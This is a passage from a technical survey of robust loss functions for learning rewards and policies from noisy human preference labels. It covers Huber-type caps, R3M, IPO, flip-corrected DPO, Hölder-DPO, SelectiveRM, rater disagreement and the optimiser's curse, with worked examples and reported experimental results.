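Moving δ a little towards t lowers the first term at the rate |t − δ| and raises the second at the rate λ, so it reduces the total only while the remaining residual is larger than λ. If |t| ≤ λ, the best correction is zero and the loss is t²/2. If t > λ, the best correction is t − λ and the loss is λ²/2 + λ(t − λ) = λt − λ²/2. Negative residuals work the same way, with |t| in place of t, and the resulting function is the Huber loss.

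In the example, a correction of 61.67 reduces the 70 to 8.33, and a much smaller one raises the 6 to 6.33. The ordinary mean of 6.33, 7, 7, 8 and 8.33 is 7.33, as before.

The absolute value is essential. With a quadratic penalty κδ²/2, the best correction is t/(1 + κ), which shrinks every residual by the same proportion. The loss remains quadratic, so the 70 has the same disproportionate influence on the estimate as it had without corrections.

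*Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) credits Sardy and colleagues with first drawing this parallel, in 2001. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, prove a version for regression that also estimates the noise scale. The nonzero corrections also show which ratings may be wrong.

### Squared loss on comparisons

A comparison has only two possible labels, so a rater cannot enter an extreme value such as 70. The log loss also limits the influence of a wrong label, because it is nearly linear when the margin m is very negative and the size of its slope levels off at 1. Replacing squared loss with Huber loss puts a similar limit on the slope for ratings.

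Comparisons lose this protection under a squared loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose such a loss for training a policy directly on comparisons, a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO). The formula for the optimal policy implies a margin for any two responses: β times the change, since the reference policy, in the logarithm of their probability ratio. Up to a constant factor, IPO minimises

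(m − ½)²

where m is this implied margin. As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, the same target of ½ applies to every pair, which strengthens the training signal for near ties and weakens it for clear preferences. At a margin of −4 the slope has size 9, compared with 0.98 for the log loss. At a margin of 4 it has size 7 and pushes a correctly ordered pair back towards ½.

IPO addresses unanimous votes rather than outliers. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and every rater prefers A. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the log loss to the implied margin, drives the probability of A to 1 whatever the value of β. IPO stops at σ(1/(2β)), which is 62 per cent for β = 1 and 99.3 per cent for β = 0.1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model is less affected by unanimous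 votes because the reward model underfits them and its rewards stay finite.

IPO is stable when a pair is fitted alone. If a share p of the votes favours A, the fitted margin is p − ½, so flipping one vote in ten moves it by 0.1 whatever p is. The steep slope matters when other comparisons have pushed a pair's margin far from its target through shared parameters.

### Capping the log loss

The derivation with corrections carries over from ratings to comparisons. Each comparison gets a correction to its margin, and the fit minimises

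−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

A negative correction would raise both terms. A positive one lowers the first term at the rate 1 − σ(m + δ) and raises the second at the rate λ, so the correction grows until the two rates are equal. That happens when m + δ reaches

m* = log(1/λ − 1)

The loss is the ordinary log loss above m* and a straight line with a slope of size λ below it. For λ = 0.3, m* is a margin of 0.85. A comparison with a margin of −4 then gets a correction of 4.85, and the slope of its loss has size 0.3 instead of 0.98. If λ is 1 or more, no comparison gets a correction, because the size of the log loss's slope is always below 1.

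The table shows the force with which one comparison raises its own margin. A negative number means that it lowers the margin.

| Margin | Log loss | Capped log loss, λ = 0.3 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 81 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −7 |

Tibshirani (2013) applied this idea to classification in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*. In one simulation she trained on 500 examples with ten features and flipped 30 per cent of the labels in one class. Accuracy on clean test data was 80.4 per cent with the ordinary log loss and 84.2 per cent with corrections. When she also flipped 10 per cent of the labels in the other class, the gain shrank from 3.8 points to 2.5. Without flips, the two methods were equally accurate.

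The smaller gain is probably more representative of preference data. The order of responses in a pair is usually arbitrary, so careless errors favour the first and second response at similar rates. Such errors shrink the fitted margins more than they change their signs.

Tibshirani also tested the method on 62 tissue samples, including nine that biologists suspected were mislabelled. The method gave nonzero corrections to seven samples, all of them among those nine.

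### The price of a cap

A cap also reduces the influence of correct labels. When λ is below 0.5, the switch point m* is positive, so some pairs get a correction even though the model already agrees with their label. At λ = 0.1, every comparison whose label the model considers less than 90 per cent likely gets one, so a positive correction is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

The cap also exaggerates genuine disagreement. If a share p of the votes on a pair favours A, with p above one half, the votes for B pull with the capped force λ, while the votes for A pull with 1 − σ(m). The forces balance when

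1 − σ(m) = λ(1 − p)/p

| Votes for A | Margin, log loss | Margin, capped (λ = 0.3) | Predicted preference for A, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.91 | 87% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.37 | 97% |

The larger margins are closer to what the raters want if the minority votes are misclicks, but they are too large if the raters really disagree. In that case the distortion is worst for near ties, because the cap more than triples the margin at 60 per cent but multiplies the one at 90 per cent by only 1.5. Since the increase is uneven, a developer can't undo it with a single value of β, as they could if every margin grew by the same factor.

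When feedback is sparse, the cap may have no effect. In the earlier example of a single vote with a quadratic penalty, the log loss has a slope of only 0.16 at the fitted margin of about 1.6. This is already below a cap of 0.3, so the fitted margin does not change. A misclick still produces a margin of −1.6, because a wrong label stands out only if other comparisons contradict it.

### R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the capped loss to reward models and call the method R3M. For each comparison, the algorithm first computes the margin m under the current reward model. It then sets the correction to

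δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

and takes a gradient step on the reward model with δ held fixed. The size of the gradient with respect to the margin is 1 − σ(m + δ), which equals λ whenever the correction is positive. R3M is therefore exactly the capped log loss, and an engineer could implement it by limiting each comparison's slope to λ, without storing any corrections.

The penalty weight λ means something different in the paper's overall objective, because that objective averages the log loss over n comparisons but sums the penalties. Taken literally, it allows a correction only if λ is below 1/n. The algorithm applies λ to each comparison separately, as in the derivation above.

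This difference matters for the paper's main theorem, which covers a finite set of prompts and responses with K separate rewards. It assumes that at most s of the n comparisons are corrupted and that both the rewards and the true corrections are bounded. With high probability, the squared error of the learned rewards is then at most a constant times

(s + K)/n

The error is an average over the compared pairs, so the bound does not limit the error on a response that nobody compared. The bound falls to zero only if the number of corrupted comparisons, s, grows more slowly than the total number, n. If raters misclick on 5 per cent of pairs, s/n stays at 0.05 however many comparisons they make. If s is no larger than K, the error falls at the same rate as with clean data.

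The theorem sets λ to 1/n in the averaged objective, which corresponds to a λ of 1 for each comparison. At that value every correction is zero, and R3M reduces to the ordinary log loss with bounded rewards. The guarantee therefore holds equally for the standard method and gives no reason to prefer a cap. It also does not show that R3M can find individual outliers, because the theorem averages the error in the corrections over all comparisons, and this average can vanish even if every correction stays at zero.

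### Robot experiments

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A program generated the labels from the true reward and introduced errors in one of three ways. It drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, gave too much weight to the end of each clip, or flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. They tried three noise levels for each type of error and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

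R3M had the higher average score in 26 of the 27 cases. The table shows the results for flips of the clearest pairs. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah: log loss / R3M | Ant: log loss / R3M | Hopper: log loss / R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
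| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

Flipping the clearest quarter of the pairs ruined both methods, so the cap reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The scores also varied widely between seeds. For HalfCheetah at 25 per cent, the standard deviation was 0.25 with the log loss and 0.29 with R3M.

R3M's gains with random Bradley–Terry labels are harder to explain. At the highest noise level, R3M raised the score from 0.53 to 0.66 for Ant and from 0.79 to 0.89 for HalfCheetah. These labels follow the model that the log loss assumes, so there are no outliers to correct, and a cap should distort the margins. With limited data, the cap may help in some other way, such as by slowing the fit to individual labels.

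Unequal tuning could also account for part of the advantage. For Ant and HalfCheetah, Bukharin and colleagues chose among nine combinations of learning rate and training length for the log loss. For R3M they combined these with nine values of λ, for 81 settings in total, and kept the one whose policy performed best. If all settings were equally good and each average score had an independent random error of 0.05, the best of 81 would still look about 0.05 better than the best of nine.

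The tests were not designed to measure over-optimisation. As in Christiano and colleagues' system, the program kept labelling new behaviour while the policy trained, so the reward model received fresh comparisons throughout training. The reported scores are for the best policy, and no plot compares the learned reward with the true one as training continues.

### Language-model experiments

For language models, Bukharin and colleagues added the corrections to DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two existing sets of human comparisons, one of dialogues and one of summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with the reference policy's on 800 test prompts per task. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties. The losses are calculated from the paper's combined score.

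| Method | Dialogue: wins / losses | Summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 / 11.2 | 57.7 / 9.0 |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1 / 11.5 | 62.1 / 11.1 |
| DPO after filtering the data | 55.1 / 20.2 | 62.6 / 10.5 |
| IPO | 54.5 / 18.1 | 55.1 / 19.0 |

R3M's win rate was over 4 percentage points higher than plain DPO's on both tasks. Its loss rate on summaries was also about 2 points higher, so its lead in wins minus losses was 3.9 points for dialogue and 2.3 for summaries. The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because with 800 prompts the standard error of each lead is roughly 3.5 points if the two methods' results are independent, and somewhat less if both tend to succeed on the same prompts.

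IPO did worse than DPO on both tasks. This is consistent with the weakness of a squared loss, but the two methods also differ in how they treat clear preferences, so the result does not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

Filtering trains DPO once, drops the pairs with a low learned margin, and trains again. It did slightly better than R3M on summaries but much worse on dialogue, and it takes twice as much computation. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped a random portion of the labels, R3M still did better than plain DPO at every level they tried.

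R3M gave a positive correction to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 per cent of the summary comparisons, from which Bukharin and colleagues infer that both datasets contain some wrong labels. Claude 3's judgements support this, as they matched the labels of the corrected pairs less often. But the percentages are poor estimates of the error rate. The dialogue data are the HH-RLHF comparisons, and Cleanlab flagged 39.0 per cent of these in Pan and colleagues' test. The R3M count also depends heavily on the choice of λ, because R3M corrects a pair only when the model's probability for its label is below 1 − λ (15, 25 or 35 per cent for the values Bukharin and colleagues tried).

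### Unusual inputs

The cap limits the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. The gradient for a weight is this slope multiplied by the difference between the two responses' values for that weight's feature, and the cap does not limit this difference.

Suppose the reward is a single weight times length. In 100 comparisons the responses differ by 0.1 units of length, and raters correctly prefer the shorter one each time. In one more comparison the responses differ by 50 units, and the rater prefers the shorter one but clicks the longer one by mistake. The log loss gives a weight of +0.044, so the learned reward rises with length. With a cap of 0.3 the weight is +0.055, which is slightly worse.

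The corrections also go to the wrong comparisons. The misclicked comparison fits the learned reward well, with a margin of 2.75, and gets no correction. The 100 correct comparisons have margins just below zero, and each gets a correction of 0.85. Statisticians call the first effect masking and the second swamping.

She and Owen found both effects in a standard test dataset of 75 points. The first ten points are outliers, and the next four are correct but have unusual inputs. Huber's method assigned large corrections to the four correct points and none to the ten outliers, and no choice of λ fixed this. Its breakdown point in regression is zero, which means that an arbitrarily small share of bad data can ruin the estimate completely. The 2014 review *Robust Linear Regression* also notes that estimates of this type do not resist outliers with unusual inputs.

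She and Owen identified all ten outliers by removing large residuals entirely instead of reducing them to λ. The corresponding loss is flat for large errors and can have several local minima.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Numerical rewards can contain extreme values even without typing errors. In *Nonlinear Bandit*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward plus heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Their algorithm fits the reward with a version of the Huber loss. If the noise has finite variance, total regret after T choices grows roughly like √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, but it grows faster with heavier tails.

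Zheng and colleagues handle unusual inputs in two ways. They assume that every action's feature vector has a length of at most 1, which rules out the 50-unit difference in the example above. They also give an observation less weight when there is little earlier data on that kind of action, which reduces the influence of a single extreme reward.

Their learner favours actions with uncertain rewards because trying them provides information. If it overrates an action, it chooses that action, gets lower rewards than it predicted and revises the estimate. A policy trained against a fixed reward model receives no such correction. Neither this work nor the R3M experiments measure how the gold reward changes as a policy is optimised more strongly against a fixed proxy, so neither shows whether a Huber-type loss limits over-optimisation.

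### Shared errors and missing comparisons

A capped loss favours the majority, so it is unsuitable for errors that raters share. If seven of ten raters choose the longer answer without reading it and the three careful raters choose the shorter one, a cap of 0.3 raises the longer answer's margin from 0.85 to 1.91.

A loss that depends only on the margins of compared pairs cannot make up for missing comparisons. In the earlier example with four responses, nobody had compared D with the others, so changing D's reward does not change any recorded margin and therefore does not change the capped loss.

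IPO has the same gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single optimal policy if the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce. Without that coverage, infinitely many policies can minimise the loss.

Theories of robust preference learning that allow for worse corruption also rely on coverage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) lets an adversary alter a fixed share of the data, including both the features of the behaviour and the labels, and its guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible behaviour. For settings with several agents, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues) gives one guarantee that requires the dataset to represent every policy of interest well enough. The dataset does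 not meet that condition for a policy that has moved to responses no rater has seen.

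## Loss functions that model flipped labels

A cap on the slope weakens every surprising label, right or wrong. Another approach is to assume how labels go wrong and build that assumption into the loss. In the simplest model, each label flips with the same probability e, whatever the responses contain. If raters truly prefer A to B with probability p, the recorded label favours A with probability

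(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) · p + e

If e = 0.2 and the true reward gap is 2, then p is 88 per cent, but A is labelled the winner only 73 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss then gives a margin of 0.99, about half the true gap.

### What uniform flips do to a reward

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. The table uses e = 0.2 and assumes unlimited votes on a single pair.

| True gap | Labels favouring the better response | Fitted margin | Fitted margin / true gap |
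|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 79% | 1.32 | 0.33 |

The fitted margin cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, but it keeps the right sign. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the rewards fitted to unlimited votes also preserve the whole ranking, so best-of-n selects the same responses as it would without flips. A KL-penalised policy moves less far from the reference policy than it should, and a lower β partly corrects this.

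The ranking can be wrong when raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose raters compare W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z, but never X with W or Z. W is better than Z by 4, X is better than Y by 1.9, and Y is better than Z by 1.9. Relative to Z, the true rewards of W and X are 4 and 3.8, but the fitted rewards are 1.32 and 1.91, so the reward model ranks X above W however many votes it is trained on.

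Small samples usually do more damage. With five votes on a pair whose true gap is 2, the majority favours the worse response 1.4 per cent of the time without flips and 13 per cent of the time at a flip rate of e = 0.2. For near ties, flips multiply the number of votes needed for a given precision by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4. This is because flips shrink the better response's lead by a factor of 1 − 2e but leave the scatter in the votes almost unchanged.

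Flips that depend on content can reverse a learned preference even with unlimited data. Suppose hurried raters flip 60 per cent of labels when the worse response is much longer. At a true reward gap of 2, the better response is preferred in only 42 per cent of these labels, and the fitted margin is −0.31. A correction that assumes a uniform flip rate below one half cannot make the margin positive again.

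### Three ways to use a flip rate

If a developer knows e, the most direct remedy is to fit the probability of the recorded label:

−log[(1 − 2e) · σ(m) + e]

With unlimited votes, this flip-aware likelihood recovers the true gap of 2, because it predicts the observed 73 per cent when σ(m) is 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which is the same model with e = 0.05.

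Label smoothing instead replaces each label with a mixture of the label and its opposite:

−(1 − e) · log σ(m) − e · log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + e · m

The right-hand side shows that smoothing adds a constant pull of size e against every label. This keeps margins finite; for example, a single vote gives a margin of 1.39 at e = 0.2. But smoothing compresses the reward a second time instead of undoing the flips, so the true gap of 2, which flips had already reduced to 0.99, falls to 0.56.

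Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead of adding it:

[−(1 − e) · log σ(m) + e · log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2e) = −log σ(m) − e · m / (1 − 2e)

The average of this corrected loss over random flips equals the ordinary log loss on the true label. Let m be the margin in favour of the true label. A flip replaces m with −m, which raises the ordinary loss by m. Flips therefore add e · m on average, and the correction term averages −e · m, so the two cancel.

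Chowdhury and colleagues call both label smoothing and the flip-aware likelihood biased, because their average values differ from the loss on clean labels. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* repeats this criticism of smoothing in a 2025 derivation of the same losses. For the flip-aware likelihood, however, the bias changes only the value of the loss and leaves its minimum at the correct margin.

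### The price of the correction

The corrected loss varies more from label to label than the ordinary loss. A flip changes the ordinary loss by the margin m and the corrected loss by m/(1 − 2e), so the correction multiplies the variance caused by flips by 1/(1 − 2e)². At a margin of 2 and a flip rate of e = 0.4, the standard deviation rises from 0.98 to 4.9, while the clean loss is 0.13.

Sparse votes cause a further problem. At e = 0.2, the correction adds a constant pull of one third towards every label. The margin therefore grows without limit if more than 80 per cent of the votes on a pair agree, as they always do when there is only one vote. The ordinary loss also has no finite minimum after a single vote, but its pull fades as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory avoids the problem by bounding the parameters.

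The result also depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. In the example with a true gap of 2 and a true e of 0.2, assuming e = 0.1 gives a margin of 1.30, and assuming e = 0.25 gives 3.1. Above about 0.27 there is no finite margin, so an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate.

Votes on one pair are not enough to estimate the flip rate e, because a 73 per cent share fits both a reward gap of 0.99 without flips and a gap of 2 with e = 0.2. A loop of comparisons, such as all three pairs among three responses, can help. If the true rewards are 4, 2 and 0 and e = 0.2, the gaps calculated from the votes without correcting for flips are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two do not add up to the third, as they would if there were no flips. Datasets with one pair per prompt contain no such loops. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that e is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation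 in practice.

### Tests of the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues mainly tested the correction on DPO, where the policy's probabilities imply the reward. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward, with scores near 1 for clearly positive reviews. They kept only pairs whose gold rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained GPT-2 large on 10,000 of these pairs.

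| Method | Gold reward, 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO with corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

They also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and optimised a policy against each with PPO. The final gold reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing helped here but not in DPO. Since smoothing does not undo flips, the gain probably comes from keeping the margins small.

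These results show that the correction works against artificial flips at a known rate. They are weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the gold reward of plain DPO fell and then partly recovered instead of declining steadily, and the table lists results by training step, not KL divergence. The PPO results are only from the end of one pass through the data.

Chowdhury and colleagues added no flips to Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and found that an assumed flip rate of 0.1 worked best. They measured each policy's win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2 per cent with the correction, 45.8 with plain DPO and 39.2 with smoothing. They chose among four flip rates for the corrected loss using its accuracy on test data, which may have slightly favoured the correction.

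Their theoretical bound on the lost reward grows like

√(C · d / n) / (1 − 2e)

where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters and C measures how much more a trained policy's features can vary than the reference policy's. If the reference policy's responses never vary in some direction that a trained policy can exploit, C is infinite. Correcting the labels does not change C.

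### When ordinary training tolerates flips

A correction may be unnecessary if only the order of responses matters. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study two clusters of prompts in a d-dimensional space. One answer is correct for the first cluster and the opposite answer for the second. They train with ordinary losses, including those of DPO and IPO, for a limited number of steps. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is at most a constant times

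exp(−d · k² / (5(2 + k)))

where k measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. For d = 4,096, as in Llama models, the exponent is about −82 at k = 0.5 but only −3.9 at k = 0.1.

The flip rate e does not appear in this bound, but it limits when the bound applies. With N comparisons, e must be below one half by a margin of order √(log N / N), and the margin must be larger when clusters are loose. The number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2e)²), up to logarithmic factors, so raising e from 0 to 0.4 again multiplies this number by about 25. Im and Li obtain nearly the same result when labels come from Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of random flips.

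They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements about AI behaviour, with artificial noise from 0 to 50 per cent and ten runs per setting. Accuracy began to decline at a higher flip rate for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, where the model's representations of the two classes were 18.3 units apart, than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, where they were 5.1 units apart. All the accuracy tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they do not show how the implied reward behaves on responses from a strongly optimised policy.

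### Letting go of extreme outliers

The corrected loss gives the most influence to the labels that contradict the model most, which are also the most likely to be flipped. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) want a label's influence to return to zero as the label becomes less plausible, a property statisticians call redescending. R3M's capped loss lacks this property because a label's influence levels off at the cap.

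Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses the following loss for each comparison, where m is the implied margin:

−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ)

The constant γ, which defaults to 2, sets how quickly the method discounts implausible labels. Differentiating the loss gives a pull of γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · (1 − σ(m))². The table compares the pulls for e = 0.2 and γ = 2. A negative pull means a label lowers its own margin.

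| Margin | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Flip-aware likelihood | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that five earlier losses, including label smoothing and the corrected loss, do not redescend. They present their own as the first alignment loss that does. The flip-aware likelihood was not among the five, and its pull also falls to zero.

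At γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO losses for a label and its opposite always add up to −1. Uniform flips at rate e therefore only multiply the average loss by 1 − 2e and subtract a constant. The best fit is the same as without flips, and the developer does not need to know e.

The drawback of this symmetry is that the loss treats a near tie as a clear preference with many labelling errors. If 51 per cent of votes on a pair favour A, those votes raise the fitted margin more than the other votes lower it, whatever its current size, so it grows without limit, though ever more slowly. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their formula only coarsely approximates the statistical divergence from which they derived it.

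### Tests of Hölder-DPO

On the film-review task, Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels and repeated each run ten times. Hölder-DPO had the highest gold reward at every flip rate, and it kept improving during training while the rival methods levelled off early. At 40 per cent it reached 0.94, below the 0.99 that Chowdhury and colleagues report for the corrected loss on nearly the same task. The corrected loss did worse in Fujisawa and colleagues' runs, so its performance seems to depend on the training settings.

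The next table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on the multilingual dialogue dataset OASST1 with 40 per cent of the labels artificially flipped. Dr. DPO is another variant of DPO designed for noisy labels.

| Method | Ministral 8B | NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Corrected loss | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. Let s be the trained model's probability for each recorded label. At γ = 2, the estimated share of clean labels is

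mean(s) · mean(s²) / mean(s³)

If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, this equals the clean share. But near ties raise the noise estimate. If no labels are wrong, and s is 1 for half the pairs and 0.5 for the rest, the formula gives 17 per cent noise. The estimate also depends on γ. In the film-review test with 40 per cent flips, it was 24 per cent at γ = 2 and 44 per cent at γ = 8.

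Fujisawa and colleagues estimate that about 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. This estimate lies between the very different figures from Cleanlab and R3M and, like them, is not a reliable count of rater mistakes. In many of the removed examples, both responses complied with a harmful request that the model should have refused, so raters had no good option and swapping the labels would not have helped.

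Removing the flagged examples still raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. This suggests that the filter helps with real comparisons, at least as judged by GPT-4. The test did not vary how strongly the policy was optimised.

### Noise that varies with the prompt

Raters make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, allows for this by comparing each label with the model's predictions for similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching example i with the prediction for example j is

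‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where z is a fixed numerical representation of a prompt and response, rᵢ is the recorded label, r̂ⱼ is the predicted reward and ℓ is the prediction loss. A matching is cheap only if the texts are similar and the prediction fits the label. The method matches a chosen share q of the data at the lowest cost, leaves out the rest, and takes a training step on the matched examples.

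Suppose four nearly identical answers have the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.75 for each. With squared loss, matching each prediction to its label gives a loss of about 0.06 for each of the first three answers and 0.56 for the last. Setting q to three quarters removes the 0 label, and training then moves the predictions towards 1.

SelectiveRM needs a value for q but not a flip rate for each prompt. Pan and colleagues found that the best q was roughly one minus the overall noise rate. Their theoretical bound on the true error of the partial matching covers only the examples that the matching keeps. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, a weakness it shares with the capped loss.

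Pan and colleagues flipped training labels but not test labels, and trained a small network on representations from an existing reward model. The table shows the mean squared error. The best competing method, ILDE, estimates the correct label distribution for each example.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | ILDE | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
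| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Most of the gain over the ordinary loss comes from leaving examples out. Without the text-similarity term, the error on HelpSteer was still only 0.065.

They also trained policies against the reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3 judged the safety of the resulting policies. For Qwen2.5 7B, the score on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 0.727 with the ordinary loss, 0.740 with ILDE and 0.745 with SelectiveRM. These scores are for finished policies, so they do not show whether SelectiveRM delays or prevents a decline under stronger optimisation.

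### Disagreement as information

All these methods treat some votes as errors, but people may disagree because they want different things. Sahu and Wells (2026) argue in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that preferences vary too much between people and contexts for one reward function to represent them.

The flip-rate model cannot distinguish disagreement between raters from flipped labels. Suppose 70 per cent of raters value A more than B by 2, and the other 30 per cent value B more than A by 2. Together they favour A in 65 per cent of votes, the same share as if everyone preferred A by 2 and 30 per cent of the labels had flipped. Correcting for a flip rate of e = 0.3 gives a margin of 2, which matches the majority's preference and ignores the minority's. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β = 1, the correction raises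 A's share of the trained policy's output from 65 to 88 per cent.

The ordinary loss does not protect the minority either, since its margin of 0.63 makes the policy produce A 99.8 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. Defenders of noise correction can also point out that annotators do misclick, and that keeping the mistaken labels serves nobody's values.

Having the same rater judge the pair twice could distinguish the two explanations. The two votes agree 79 per cent of the time when raters hold opposing values, but only 55 per cent when raters share values and 30 per cent of labels flip at random. Most preference datasets do not contain such repeats.

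A developer who cannot tell errors from minority views also has to decide how to weight surprising labels. Hölder-DPO and SelectiveRM give these labels less weight. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead shift weight towards the examples with the highest loss in each training batch, because they want a reward model that still works when the mix of prompts changes. In a batch of 100, moving a tenth of the total weight can make the highest-loss example count eleven times as much. This helps if the example represents a neglected kind of prompt and hurts if its label is a misclick.

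Another option is to learn several rewards. Sahu and Wells cite earlier work that fits a mixture of reward models and then chooses the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest reward. In the example, suppose each group assigns a reward of 2 to its preferred response and 0 to the other. Always producing A gives the majority 2 and the minority 0, while producing A and B equally often gives each group an average of 1.

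## Missing comparisons: shrinking to a default or assuming the worst

Raters never see most of the responses a policy could write, and correcting wrong labels does not determine how a reward model should score those unseen responses. The model can give them a default score, such as the average, or treat them as bad. Both approaches address a general problem with choosing the option with the highest estimate.

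### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate and trusts that estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 more than the option is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, named this effect and showed that it is general.

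The proof is short. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value, and suppose the analyst picks option i when the best option is really j. Then Vᵢ is at least Vⱼ, and μᵢ is at most μⱼ, so

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The right side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left side, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

Best-of-n selects responses in the same way. If n responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is on average 1.8 too high for n = 16 and 3.2 too high for n = 1,000.

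The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. The table shows results for three options whose true values are a fixed gap apart. The figures come from a *Correction* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation error had made the disappointment figures in the original paper too low. The original figure for a gap of 1 was 0.22.

| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average disappointment |
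|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

### Weighting estimates by their reliability

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value and then choose the highest posterior mean. If the prior has variance τ² and the estimate's noise has variance σ², then

posterior mean = prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] · (estimate − prior mean)

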